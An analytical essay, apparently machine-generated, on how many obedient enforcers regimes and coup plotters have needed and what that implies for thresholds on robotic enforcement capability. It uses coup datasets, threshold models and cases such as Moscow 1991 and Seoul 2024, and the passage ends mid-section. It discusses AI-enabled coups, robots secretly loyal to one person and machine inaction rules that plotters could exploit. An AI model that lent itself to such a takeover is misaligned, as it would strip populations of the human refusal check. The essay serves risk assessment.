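# How Many Loyal Enforcers Regimes Have Needed, and What That Implies for Robotic Capability Thresholds

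## Why rulers depend on enforcers who could refuse

People who seize or keep power illegitimately depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. Suppose a president loses an election, declares the result void and orders 100,000 soldiers and police to clear the crowds off the streets. Many obey. Others report sick or drive to the square and do nothing, and a few units join the crowd. How many have to obey for the president to stay in office? And if the president also has machines that can patrol, watch and shoot, how many of the people who disobeyed could those machines replace?

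Enforcers are the soldiers, police, secret police and militia whom a ruler can order to coerce a population. The refusal check is the limit that their ability to refuse orders places on the ruler's power. Armies have split and police have stayed at home in many countries, and some of the rulers survived, so there is plenty of historical evidence on how many enforcers must obey. There is very little on how machines would change that number. The question comes from people who study AI risk and think machines may one day do enough of the enforcers' work that human refusal stops mattering.

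### The argument that machines could remove the check

The worry predates current AI systems. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which pick targets and fire without meaningful human supervision. Its main concern was civilians in wartime, but one sentence in the summary says that emotionless robots could let dictators crack down on their populations without fearing that the troops would turn against them. Defenders of such weapons replied that robots also wouldn't kill out of panic or anger. Both points can be true, since removing emotion would prevent massacres by frightened conscripts as well as refusals to fire.

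Tom Malinowski, then Washington director of Human Rights Watch, argued in a commentary for the organisation (2012) that tyrants cannot always count on human armies, because most people have limits that come from morality, empathy, revulsion, loyalty to their community or fear of punishment. His examples were the plotters who tried to restore communist rule in the Soviet Union in 1991, Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia. A ruler with autonomous drones would have an army that never refuses an order.

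Refusal worked in every case on that list, so the list is good evidence that refusal can bring down a ruler, but it doesn't show how often that happens or how much refusal is necessary. Fear of punishment also fits oddly among the motives. A soldier who worries about a future trial is guessing who will be in power by then, so some of what looks like conscience may be a prediction about who will hold power.

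Anthropic has since put the argument into a document that it uses to train its Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that people who grab power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. They call this need a "natural check", because a clearly illegitimate action becomes difficult or impossible when enough people refuse to go along. Advanced AI could remove the check by doing the work of the people who refuse. They therefore ask Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have required, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks, just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

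That rule is clear enough for Anthropic's general-access models, but the document does not fully fit some of the company's specialised models, and it does not bind anyone else who builds a robot. The passage also gives no number for "enough people", which is reasonable in a statement of values but less helpful to anyone deciding when a particular machine has become dangerous.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper about people gradually losing influence over institutions as AI takes over the work, describes two ways in which police, intelligence services and armies keep a government responsive to the wishes of the population. First, the government cannot antagonise its own forces too much, or do too much harm to the groups they recruit from, because the forces might overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Second, the forces can refuse particular orders,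 either as whole organisations or as individuals. The paper notes that even a totalitarian state needs human agents to staff its security apparatus.

They expect AI to weaken both ties. They also describe a separate effect, in which a state with good enough surveillance stops unrest before it puts any pressure on the government. This reduces the work of enforcement without replacing any enforcers, so fewer of them ever receive an order they might want to refuse.

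Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought. They argue that a leader must earn and keep the loyalty of human soldiers, whereas developers could build an AI workforce to be loyal to a single person. In one of their scenarios, tension with a rival state leads a military to buy robots that fully replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, pushes for the robots to follow presidential orders, and in the rush nobody decides what they should do when an order conflicts with the law. The head of state later gives an illegal order, which the robots carry out in some circumstances.

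Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not treat this as the default outcome, because they expect strong pressure to make military systems follow the law. They also assume AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, which could surpass top human experts and run robots that do everything a soldier does. But they do not assume that a whole army must be automated first, because they say a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.

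Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as quoted by Mike Magee, that the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei fears that autocracies could use swarms of fully autonomous weapons, among other technologies.

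These sources agree, but they come from a fairly small circle of people. The Forethought report's acknowledgements thank Joseph Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, who are both named as authors in Anthropic's constitution. The sources all describe the same plausible mechanism, but none of them measured it.

### Reasons to doubt that refusal would disappear

*From Substitution to Augmentation* (Internet Governance Project, 2025) argues from history that new military technology has mostly replaced older technology, not soldiers, and has given soldiers more to do. Tanks, for example, replaced horses and expanded the cavalryman's role. If robots follow that pattern, people will still operate and repair them, and any of those people can refuse.

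That seems right about the past, and it would leave some of the check that refusal provides. How much would remain depends on how many human enforcers the ruler still needs, because a ruler who needs a tenth as many can rely on the most willing tenth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on a much smaller coalition of supporters. The check could therefore fail well before the last human leaves the force, which is why it is worth looking for a threshold short of full automation.

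A different objection is that machines may not be loyal. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI agents only simulate emotion and ethics and lack the psychology through which a state motivates or punishes people. A regime cannot put them on trial or jail them. The paper concludes that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense, and that AI makes authoritarian states less secure in the longer run.

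This is a serious problem for a ruler whose machines are hard to control. It is less serious if the machines reliably follow instructions, because a robot can clear a street for a regime without feeling anything about it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions in a footnote that a regime could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. That would deal with loyalty that drifts over time, but it assumes that somebody has built the perfectly loyal model and can tell that they have.

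Given both objections, and Anthropic's hope that its models would refuse, a count of machines is no better than a count of soldiers unless one also knows whose orders the machines would carry out.

### Grades of disobedience and measures of force

Enforcers can fail a ruler without coming close to mutiny. They can stay away, stand aside, or stall by asking for the order in writing or arriving after the crowd has gone home. Doing any of these without changing sides is passive defection. Defection means an open break with the ruler, through public refusal or a change of sides.

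The grade matters because passive defection has opposite effects in different situations. Soldiers who stay in their barracks help a small group trying to take over a government, since the group only needs them not to intervene. But if a huge crowd is marching on the palace, the same inaction may end the regime. Anyone who reads that "most of the army stayed neutral" has to know which situation it describes before drawing a number from it.

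Three measures of force are easy to confuse:

- Nominal force is all the enforcers a regime has on paper.
- Usable force is the enforcers it can count on to obey an order to use violence against its own population.
- Required force is the number a given task would take if all of them obeyed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the president from the opening has a nominal force of 100,000, of whom 40,000 would obey an order to shoot, and that clearing the streets takes 60,000. The president is 20,000 short, so machines would have to do a third of the work. They would not have to replace all 60,000 people who would refuse.

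Of the three figures, only nominal force is easy to look up, and it is a poor guide to the other two. Usable force depends on the order, since someone who will guard a ministry may not fire on a crowd. It also depends on what each unit expects the others to do, which can change in an afternoon. Finally, it depends on coup-proofing, the measures rulers take to stop the armed forces from overthrowing the government, such as setting up rival units or recruiting by loyalty.

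The automated share is the fraction of the required enforcement work that machines do instead of people. This differs from machines' share of the force, because a camera network, for example, might do the watching of many officers but make no arrests. The replacement rate accounts for this difference by measuring how many human enforcers one machine replaces on a given task, minus the people needed to operate and repair it.

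### Three tasks that need different numbers

Seizing the centre of government, stopping a mass uprising and ruling an unwilling population for years require different amounts of force, so a figure for one can be badly wrong for another.

Seizing the centre of government means taking control of the capital's main institutions and getting everyone else to accept the takeover. A small force can be enough. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson says someone with a tenth of the military could succeed if the others hesitate, even though most of them back the incumbent. They can hesitate because they do not know how many others support the incumbent, and nobody wants to be the first to oppose what looks like the winning side. Davidson concedes that the plotters would lose if two thirds of the military backed the incumbent and all of them knew it.

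Stopping a mass uprising takes more force than taking over a government, because crowds may gather in many places at once and come back the next day. The ruler also has less usable force, because the enforcers are ordered to hurt civilians, some of whom they may know. Enforcers who wait to see who wins help the plotters in a takeover, but they don't help a ruler facing an uprising. Malinowski's list mixes the two tasks. Mubarak and Ben Ali faced uprisings, while the Soviet plotters of 1991 were trying to take over a government, and there is no reason to expect the same amount of refusal to have been decisive in both.

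Ruling an unwilling population for years also depends on people who never carry a weapon. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that took power in a coup but gave way to a more democratic one after dissatisfaction spread through so many parts of society that the country could not function. Kulveit and colleagues say more generally that democratic states collect taxes and keep order mostly through voluntary compliance. A state that loses this compliance has to use more coercion or find replacements to do the work. The natural measure for ruling an unwilling population is force density, the number of enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants of the area a ruler wants to control.

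Automation could increase or decrease the force a regime needs. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience might lose their effect once AI workers can replace the strikers. *Algorithmic A-Legality* expects productivity gains from automation to create a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens, and a regime would have to control them too. Nobody yet knows which effect would be larger, but it probably depends on whether the people who lose their work also lose their income.

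### What an evaluator would do with a number

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or regulator picks in advance. A system that reaches it triggers some duty, such as further tests, stronger safeguards or a halt to deployment. For some dangers, an evaluator can measure something close to the relevant ability in a laboratory. For robotic enforcers, tests can establish whether a robot can patrol a street or detain a person, and roughly how many officers it would replace, but not how much of that work a regime needs to survive a revolt. Nobody could or should run an experiment to find that out. The closest substitute is the record of what happened when different proportions of human enforcers refused, which is why a historical number would be useful.

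Proposals for regulation already depend on a number of this kind without specifying it. Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. It also recommends that companies and outside auditors test whether AI systems are becoming dangerously capable at military research, and that oversight increase by the time those capabilities are "sufficiently powerful". An official enforcing these recommendations would need to know how many systems are enough for a coup and what level of capability counts as sufficiently powerful.

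A capability threshold based on how many loyal enforcers a regime needs would be unusual, because it depends on how many machines a government has deployed as well as on what each can do. Governments could in principle count the robots, but checking whom the robots obey is harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a nuclear treaty used neutron readings to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors have no comparable test for AI systems, so they would have no similar way to tell apart two robots of the same model that follow different people's orders.

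Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of a regime's enforcement would have to be automated before human refusal stopped mattering. One figure that slightly resembles such an estimate comes from Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. He predicted in Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024) that robots and other smart machinery would make up as much as a third of the US military within 10 to 15 years. This is a forecast of what an army will buy, and it doesn't estimate how much of the work of repression those machines could do or what share of that work would be decisive.

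Davidson's figure is more relevant to the question. When the AXRP interviewer suggested that a plotter would want all military AI systems to share the same loyalty, Davidson answered that 10% would be enough if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. Davidson was illustrating a mechanism and did not derive the figure from a set of cases. It also applies only to seizing the centre of government, where inaction helps the plotter. Whether 10% is even the right order of magnitude for that task depends on how soldiers decide whom to follow when they cannot see what the others will do.

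## Models of disobedience and the record of coups

A soldier who refuses an order alone can expect a court martial, while one who refuses along with half the army is probably safe. So when soldiers are ordered to clear a square, each has a reason to guess what the others will do. The number who refuse depends on those guesses as well as on how many soldiers dislike the ruler.

### How refusal spreads

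The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the standard model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person chooses between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out, and the costs and benefits depend on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before the benefits of joining exceed the costs for that person. Given everyone's thresholds, the model can be used to calculate how many people will eventually join.

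The same model applies to enforcers if refusing an order takes the place of joining a riot. Suppose there are 100 military units with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The unit with threshold 0 refuses whatever the others do. Its refusal is enough for the unit with threshold 1 to refuse, and those two are enough for the unit with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have refused, even though half of them would have obeyed if fewer than 50 others had refused.

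If the unit with threshold 1 instead waits for two refusals, the first unit refuses, nobody follows, and 99 units obey. Granovetter compared two groups that differed in just this way. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a survey of the soldiers' willingness to refuse would give almost the same result in both cases.

A unit that never refuses has a similar effect. It might be a presidential guard whose members owe their careers to the ruler, or a force of machines. If it replaces the unit with threshold 50, only 50 units refuse, because the next unit would need to see 51 refusals first. If it replaces the unit with threshold 99, the other 99 all refuse.

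The spacing of the other thresholds matters too. A second imaginary army has two units at each threshold from 0 to 49, so the number of refusals soon exceeds the next units' thresholds. The table shows how many units refuse in each army when ten of the 100 never do, depending on where those ten would otherwise have come in the order of refusal.

| Place of the ten loyal units | Refusals with one unit per threshold | Refusals with two units per threshold |
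|---|---|---|
| The last ten | 90 | 90 |
| 46th to 55th | 45 | 90 |
| Every tenth place | 9 | 90 |
| The first ten | 0 | 0 |
| Random places, on average | about 8 | about 89 |

In the second army, once *r* units have refused, 2(*r* + 1) units have a low enough threshold to refuse, and refusal keeps spreading as long as more than *r* of them are not loyal. Stopping it takes more than *r* + 1 loyal units among those 2(*r* + 1), so ten loyal units can stop it only if they are concentrated among the units with the lowest thresholds. The first army has no spare units to keep refusal spreading, so a single loyal unit stops it at any position.

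In every row of the table, 10% of the force is loyal, but the number of refusals ranges from 0 to 90. An evaluator who knew only that machines made up a tenth of a country's enforcers could therefore say very little about whether refusal would still work there.

But the first army is too fragile to be realistic. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the thresholds, and so easier to predict. In the example, a unit that normally waits for two refusals might sometimes refuse after one, and refusals would then spread past the gap. Real soldiers are surely at least that erratic. Every unit in the model also sees how many others have refused, whereas a real unit may know about the battalion down the road and hear rumours about the rest.

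Thresholds are also hard to observe before a crisis. *Now out of Never* (Kuran 1991) explains why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part in them. People who privately despised their governments supported them in public, which made the governments look invincible. Opposition could grow explosively once enough people lost their fear. Susanne Lohmann later studied how the size of each protest in Leipzig informed the people who had stayed at home. Kuran was writing about citizens, but soldiers have at least as much reason to hide their opinions, since their superiors can jail them. Generals may therefore be sincerely mistaken when they tell a ruler whether the troops will obey.

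Granovetter's model takes the thresholds as given. Economists often derive them from a global game, in which people decide whether to join an attack on a regime whose strength none of them knows exactly. Each gets a slightly different impression of that strength and joins if the regime seems weaker than some cutoff. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) applies such a model to coups, treating each country in each year as a separate game.

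If enforcers reason like this, robots could make them less likely to refuse orders without doing any enforcement. A unit that believed the ruler had a large force of obedient robots would think the regime was stronger, so it would need more evidence that others were refusing before it risked refusing too. The robots wouldn't have to work well to have this effect, as long as the soldiers thought they did.

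### Rulers have to pay the people with the guns

Threshold models leave out what enforcers want in return for obeying. A ruler who cannot survive without soldiers has to give them money, weapons and a say in how the country is run, which all make it easier for them to take over.

A dictator who faces mass opposition that only the army can defeat must equip the army to defeat it. The army can then demand autonomy and policy concessions, and threaten to intervene if it does not get them. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *Contracting on Violence* (2013), called this a moral hazard problem in repression, meaning that one party can exploit an arrangement that the other depends on.

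In Svolik's model, military intervention is most likely when the threat from the population is moderate. If the threat is small, the ruler can keep the army weak and rely on the police. If it is very large, the ruler gives the army whatever it asks for, so the army has no need to intervene. When the threat is moderate, the ruler and the army bargain over how much the army is worth, and the army may intervene if either side presses the other too hard.

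R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev looked at the same problem in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015). The dilemma is that an army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. McMahon and Slantchev argue that governments facing serious enemies do not run the greatest risk of a coup, even though they need strong armies, because officers who seized power would face the same enemy.

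A much simplified version of their reasoning shows why this matters. Suppose a coup succeeds with probability *p*, that holding power is worth *V* to the officers, and that failure costs them *C*. They stay loyal if their pay *w* is at least what they would expect from a coup:

$$w \geq pV - (1-p)C$$

With *p* = 0.5, *V* = 100 and *C* = 50, the ruler has to pay the officers 25. If the new junta would face an enemy that it has only a 60% chance of holding off, power is worth 60 to the officers instead of 100, and pay of 5 is enough. (This ignores the danger that the enemy poses to their pay if they stay loyal.) McMahon and Slantchev attribute the risk of a coup to disagreement about the enemy. A ruler who thinks the threat is worse than the officers do will expect more loyalty than the officers feel.

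The argument is more convincing for foreign enemies than for a crowd in the capital. Officers who overthrow a president can't usually make an invading army go home, but they may be able to satisfy protesters, who often want the president gone too. Mass opposition therefore gives enforcers more bargaining power than an invasion does.

Machines that obeyed without pay would take most of this bargaining power away from soldiers. Some of it would probably go to the people who could update, repair or disable the machines, who might be a much smaller group than an army. A ruler might find it easier to watch 200 technicians than 200,000 soldiers, but each technician would be much harder to replace, so the ruler would not necessarily be safer from a coup.

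### Security elites who stand aside

Rulers sometimes fall without any unit rebelling. Thomas Apolte (2022) observes in *Mass Protests, Security-Elite Defection, and Revolution* that a regime can survive even intense mass protest as long as its security elite, the people who run the army and police, does not defect. Earlier research had found that protests make coups more likely, but many regimes collapsed under protest without a coup. Apolte's case studies show that the security elite had passively abandoned those regimes.

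Apolte models this as another coordination problem. A police chief who stands aside alone gets dismissed or worse, but if the whole security elite stands aside together, the ruler has nobody left to enforce a punishment. Apolte shows why mass protests can lead the elite to coordinate in this way, and works out the conditions that make it likely.

Standing aside is safer for an individual officer than joining a coup. An officer who joins a coup that fails has openly committed treason, but one who was slow to send reinforcements can blame traffic or a confusing order. A huge crowd makes such excuses plausible, and it gives every officer reason to think the others are probably considering them too. The thresholds for standing aside should therefore be lower than those for open rebellion, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

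A regime may therefore start to lose usable force at the top of its chain of command. It could have 50,000 constables willing to clear the streets and still fail because a dozen commanders never sent them. Robots that could do a constable's job would not fix this if orders still had to pass through the same dozen people. Software that passed orders directly from the ruler to the robots might fix it, even if the robots did only a small part of the physical work.

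### Coups as coordination among soldiers

Coups are the best available evidence on what a small force can do against a much larger one. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, covers 471 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants.

Singh thinks coups are coordination games, and rejects the familiar views of them as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as elections among officers, which the more popular side wins. Good Authority's short review of the book, *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, quotes the definition of coordination games as situations in which everyone has an incentive to do what others are doing, and so acts on beliefs about what the others will do. Plotters win by convincing the rest of the armed forces that they have already won.

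The interviews support this. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little influence on which side they took. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they tried to pick the likely winner. This would also explain why coups are rarely bloody. *#Reviewing Seizing Power* (Beth Rabinowitz, The Strategy Bridge), a review of Singh's book, reports that officers told him they were reluctant to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or start a firefight within their own army.

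Singh calls creating this belief "making a fact". In the AXRP interview, Davidson gave an example from the book. The plotters call a meeting of the top commanders and announce that everyone present supports the coup. Some of them may never have agreed to support it, but when nobody objects, each sees that the others haven't objected either. The balance of power in the country may therefore change before any soldiers leave the barracks.

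Generals succeed at coups more often than captains, as we would expect if beliefs matter this much, because people are more likely to believe a general who says that the army is on board. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) covers 477 coup attempts by military officers from 1950 to 2017. Plotters who already belonged to the political elite, such as service chiefs and junta members, succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for all other officers, whom the study calls combat officers.

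Political position separates elite coups from combat officers' coups, whereas Singh classified coups by rank alone. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he led Egypt's 1952 coup, which counts as a combat officers' coup even though a general took part. His move against that general in 1954 counts as an elite coup because he was on the junta by then. Singh put generals at the top, majors to colonels in the middle, and everyone up to captain at the bottom. Albrecht and colleagues count 197 of Singh's 471 coup attempts as coming from the middle and the bottom.

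The gap of 47 percentage points is large, but it doesn't prove that beliefs are the cause. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power* that has the same title as the book, points out that higher rank may bring more hard power, since a general can send more troops. But the officers in Singh's middle group command the actual fighting units. Both explanations are probably partly right. Separating them would require a count of the troops on each side in each coup, and Albrecht and colleagues say only that their dataset will include the resources that plotters used.

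The Strategy Bridge's review gives a counterexample from Ghana. In 1967, plotters took control of outgoing messages, and the confusion discouraged senior officers from opposing them. The attempt still collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. Singh counts this as a coup that nearly succeeded through good messaging. Rabinowitz thinks it shows that loyalty mattered more than messaging, which seems the more natural reading. Orbach adds that Singh's sample starts in 1950, which leaves out many European, Chinese and Japanese coups, and that seven of the eight detailed case studies come from Ghana.

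### Why half of all coups succeed

In Singh's data, 238 of the 471 attempts succeeded, which is almost exactly half. Five other datasets in Albrecht and colleagues' comparison, including their own, give rates between 40% and 51%, depending on what each counts as a coup and how long the plotters must hold on. (Albrecht and colleagues require ten days, while the best-known earlier dataset requires seven.)

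About half of coup attempts succeed, but that rate is a poor guide to a small armed group's chances against a typical government, as Francesco Capozza (2026) explains in *When Coups Win*. Plotters choose when to act, and they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. The success rate therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept for the reward more than how strong the governments were. If governments became twice as hard to overthrow, plotters would wait for better opportunities. There would be fewer attempts, and about half might still succeed.

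The same problem affects the number of attempts. According to *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, coups might become rarer because regimes are stronger, incentives to rebel are weaker, or what people know or how they coordinate has changed. So a country that has had no coup for decades may have loyal soldiers or disloyal ones who can't identify each other.

Capozza also argues that weight in a struggle within the elite comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, so supporters with none of these add nothing, however many there are. This fits Capozza's finding that the actors with the least firepower had the highest success rates. It also makes it hard to infer a critical share of the army from the record. A guard commander with 300 soldiers inside the palace may matter more than a division on the border, but the guard would be a negligible percentage of the army's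 total strength.

### Ten percent and a few battalions

Davidson's figure of 10%, from the AXRP interview, follows from Singh's account and depends on the other 90% doing nothing. Forethought's claim about a few battalions similarly depends on the plotters being able to prevent other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has 300 to 1,000 soldiers, so three of them would be about 1% to 3% of an army of 100,000.

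Both claims plausibly describe what can happen. A coup that succeeds with 2% of the army is no harder to explain than the first imaginary army, in which one unit's refusal brings along 99 others. But the outcome depends mostly on the condition about everyone else, which human soldiers don't reliably satisfy. One reason, in Capozza's model, is that the winners of a coup purge the losers. Undecided people therefore have an incentive to pick a side early, since waiting is safe only if the eventual winner forgives it.

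The condition is even harder to meet in an established democracy. Forethought says coups are rare in such countries because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If so, a tenth of the army that turned against the government would face soldiers who already expected most of their colleagues to resist, and Davidson agrees that a minority loses in that situation.

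Machines could meet the condition much better than people do. A developer worried about robots taking part in a coup might well program them to stop and wait whenever it is unclear who holds lawful authority. This rule would be a safeguard if every machine had it, but if somebody secretly controlled 10% of the machines, it would keep the other 90% from intervening.

### Moscow, Turkey and Seoul

Three failed attempts show which part of the condition gave way when real soldiers were involved.

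In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Estimates usually put the force they sent into Moscow at about 4,000 soldiers, roughly 0.1% of the Soviet armed forces, with some 350 tanks. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a far smaller force. Rabinowitz writes that all the high-level officers supported the coup, so it should have succeeded if the number of commanders on each side decided the outcome.

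Orbach, following Singh, describes how Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. A few tank crews did go over to the parliament, and officers of Alpha, a KGB assault unit, later said they had been unwilling to storm the building. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey and called off the attack at the last moment. The refusal check worked here mostly because the plotters expected refusal, and it can't be known how many of the 4,000 would have fired.

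The Turkish attempt of July 2016 was larger. Turkey's General Staff said afterwards that 8,651 military personnel had taken part, about 1.5% of the armed forces, with tanks, helicopters and fighter jets. The plotters acted much as Singh describes, seizing the state broadcaster and announcing that they were in charge. But they failed to kill or capture President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, who addressed the country over an iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, all the major opposition parties condemned the coup, and much of the rest of the military opposed it.

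Singh had concluded that civilians and street protests rarely matter once a coup is under way, but Orbach thinks Turkey is a reason to reconsider. The crowd probably mattered because it physically blocked some vehicles and showed every undecided officer that the outcome was not settled. In a country where everybody has a phone, plotters can't do much to counter that impression by capturing one television station.

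On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly and other sites. Prosecutors later put the total at about 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police. Nearly 300 soldiers reached the assembly grounds, some by helicopter, but 190 members got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon had declared it. No members were dragged out, although the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon had ordered him to have this done.

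When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the assembly's quick vote to the resistance of citizens and to the passive way soldiers and police carried out their duties. This is a clear official description of passive defection. The troops went where Yoon sent them, and some broke windows to get into the assembly building, but they didn't use the force the plan required.

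None of the three attempts involved close to 10% of the armed forces, so none tests Davidson's figure. They better test the claim about battalions, since each involved the equivalent of at least two. Orbach describes an older failure, in which more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers occupied large parts of central Tokyo in February 1936. The undecided officers at first considered joining them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and within days the rebels' own soldiers deserted. A few battalions can be enough, as Forethought says, but they clearly often aren't, and four hand-picked failures can't show how often they fall short.

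The failures also differ in what obedient machines would have changed. In Moscow and Seoul, the coup leaders' problem was the troops they were relying on. If machines that did exactly what they were told had replaced those few thousand people, well under 1% of the armed forces, the leaders would have had no reason to fear refusal or passivity from them. Yeltsin and the South Korean assembly might still have won, since the rest of the army could have turned on the coup leaders.

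In Turkey, by contrast, the main obstacle was people outside the plot. Replacing the 8,651 soldiers with as many robots would not have made the other 98.5% of the military stand aside or persuaded the opposition parties to keep quiet. Many more of the people around the tanks might have died, and it is hard to guess whether this would have ended the resistance or brought more of the army in against the coup.

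### What happens the next morning

A minority of the army that takes over the centre of government also gains command of the rest. According to Davidson, once everyone accepts that the new ruler has the backing of the armed forces, society has an incentive to work within the new order, and the remaining problems are details of organisation. Soldiers who stood aside during the coup return to duty the next day under the new leadership, so after a coup by 10% of the army, the other 90% still do most of the enforcing.

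This is why the number of enforcers needed for a coup can't be used as the number needed to control a hostile country. In a hypothetical country of 20 million people with 100,000 enforcers, a force density of 5 per 1,000, plotters with 10,000 of those enforcers might capture the capital in a night if the rest did nothing. But if the rest continued to do nothing, the new ruler would have only 0.5 enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants, spread over every town, and the inaction that made the coup possible would make it hard to control the country.

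The same applies to machines that default to inaction. For the plotters to benefit for more than a few days, the idle 90% would eventually have to accept the new ruler's orders, or the loyal 10% would have to be productive enough to do without them. In the invented country, each loyal machine would need to do the work of ten of the old enforcers just to restore the previous density, and a population that had just watched someone seize its government might well need more policing than before.

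## Statistical studies of defection during mass uprisings

Political scientists have compared hundreds of uprisings, and the outcome seems to depend a great deal on whether the security forces break with the ruler, although many rulers have fallen without such a break. But the main datasets only record whether a large break happened, and estimating an automation threshold requires knowing how many enforcers took part.

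### Campaigns that won with and without defection

Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which they later expanded into a book, is the standard comparison of nonviolent and violent campaigns. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, almost all of which aimed to change a regime, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its goals within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%.

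For each campaign, Stephan and Chenoweth coded defection by the security forces as yes or no. They counted only "large-scale, systematic breakdowns" in carrying out the regime's orders, which excluded ordinary desertion by individuals. They write that defections made success 46 times more likely among the 94 nonviolent campaigns in their analysis.

The 46-fold figure is a ratio of odds. It can't be a ratio of probabilities, because 46 times any probability above about 2% exceeds 100%. Leaving partial successes aside, a campaign with a 30% chance of success has odds of 3 to 7, and 46 times that is 138 to 7, or a 95% chance. With so few campaigns, the exact multiple means little. Among 234 violent and nonviolent campaigns that met a violent crackdown, the odds of success were 4.4 times as high with defections, and among violent campaigns alone the effect was not statistically significant.

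*Interacting with Security Forces* (Nennstiel 2025), a review of research on disobedience, quotes a later estimate from the book that major defections raised the likelihood of success by nearly 60% across 80 nonviolent campaigns. If that means percentage points, the increase is about as large as the jump from 30% to 95%.

Defections occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, however, so almost half succeeded without a breakdown large enough to count as a defection. In an article on the risks of defection, Chenoweth gives the example of South Africa, where the security forces kept up mass repression in the black townships until the end. Boycotts of white businesses, international sanctions and divestment forced the government to negotiate anyway, and replacing the police with machines would not have reduced that pressure.

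### The 3.5% finding

Chenoweth also used the data to ask how many protesters had been enough. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes the rule as the claim that no government has withstood a challenge by 3.5% of its population during a peak event. The count includes only people at the largest single event, usually a demonstration. Chenoweth first presented the rule in a 2013 talk, building on earlier work by the political scientist Mark Lichbach, according to an overview by Commons Library, an online library for activists.

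The 3.5% rule has at least one exception. Bahrain's nonviolent movement of 2011 to 2014 decisively failed, although over 6% of the population took part at its peak. Chenoweth now describes the rule as a tendency, not a law, and adds that most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as turnout and often come before it, so a movement that can bring 3.5% of a country onto the streets may have been likely to win for other reasons.

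The movements in the data also weren't trying to reach 3.5%, because the figure wasn't yet known. Chenoweth has warned, according to Commons Library, that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once movements aim for the number, particularly if they skip the years of organising that used to produce such crowds. Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful since the original study. Chenoweth attributes this decline in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* to cleverer governments and changes in the movements themselves.

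The 3.5% is a share of the population, not of the enforcers. In the invented country of 20 million people with 100,000 enforcers, it means 700,000 protesters, or seven for every enforcer. The rule gives no figure for how many of the 100,000 refuse orders when facing such a crowd. The government might fall because enforcers refuse, or because even 100,000 obedient enforcers can't clear that many people from the streets.

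Larger campaigns tend to see more defections. Nennstiel quotes the book's estimate that the largest nonviolent campaigns have about a 60% chance of producing defections, over 50% more than the smallest. Nennstiel also reviews a comparison by Alexei Anisin (2020), who found that nonviolent campaigns produced defections only if they had more than 100,000 participants.

### Rulers who fell although the army obeyed

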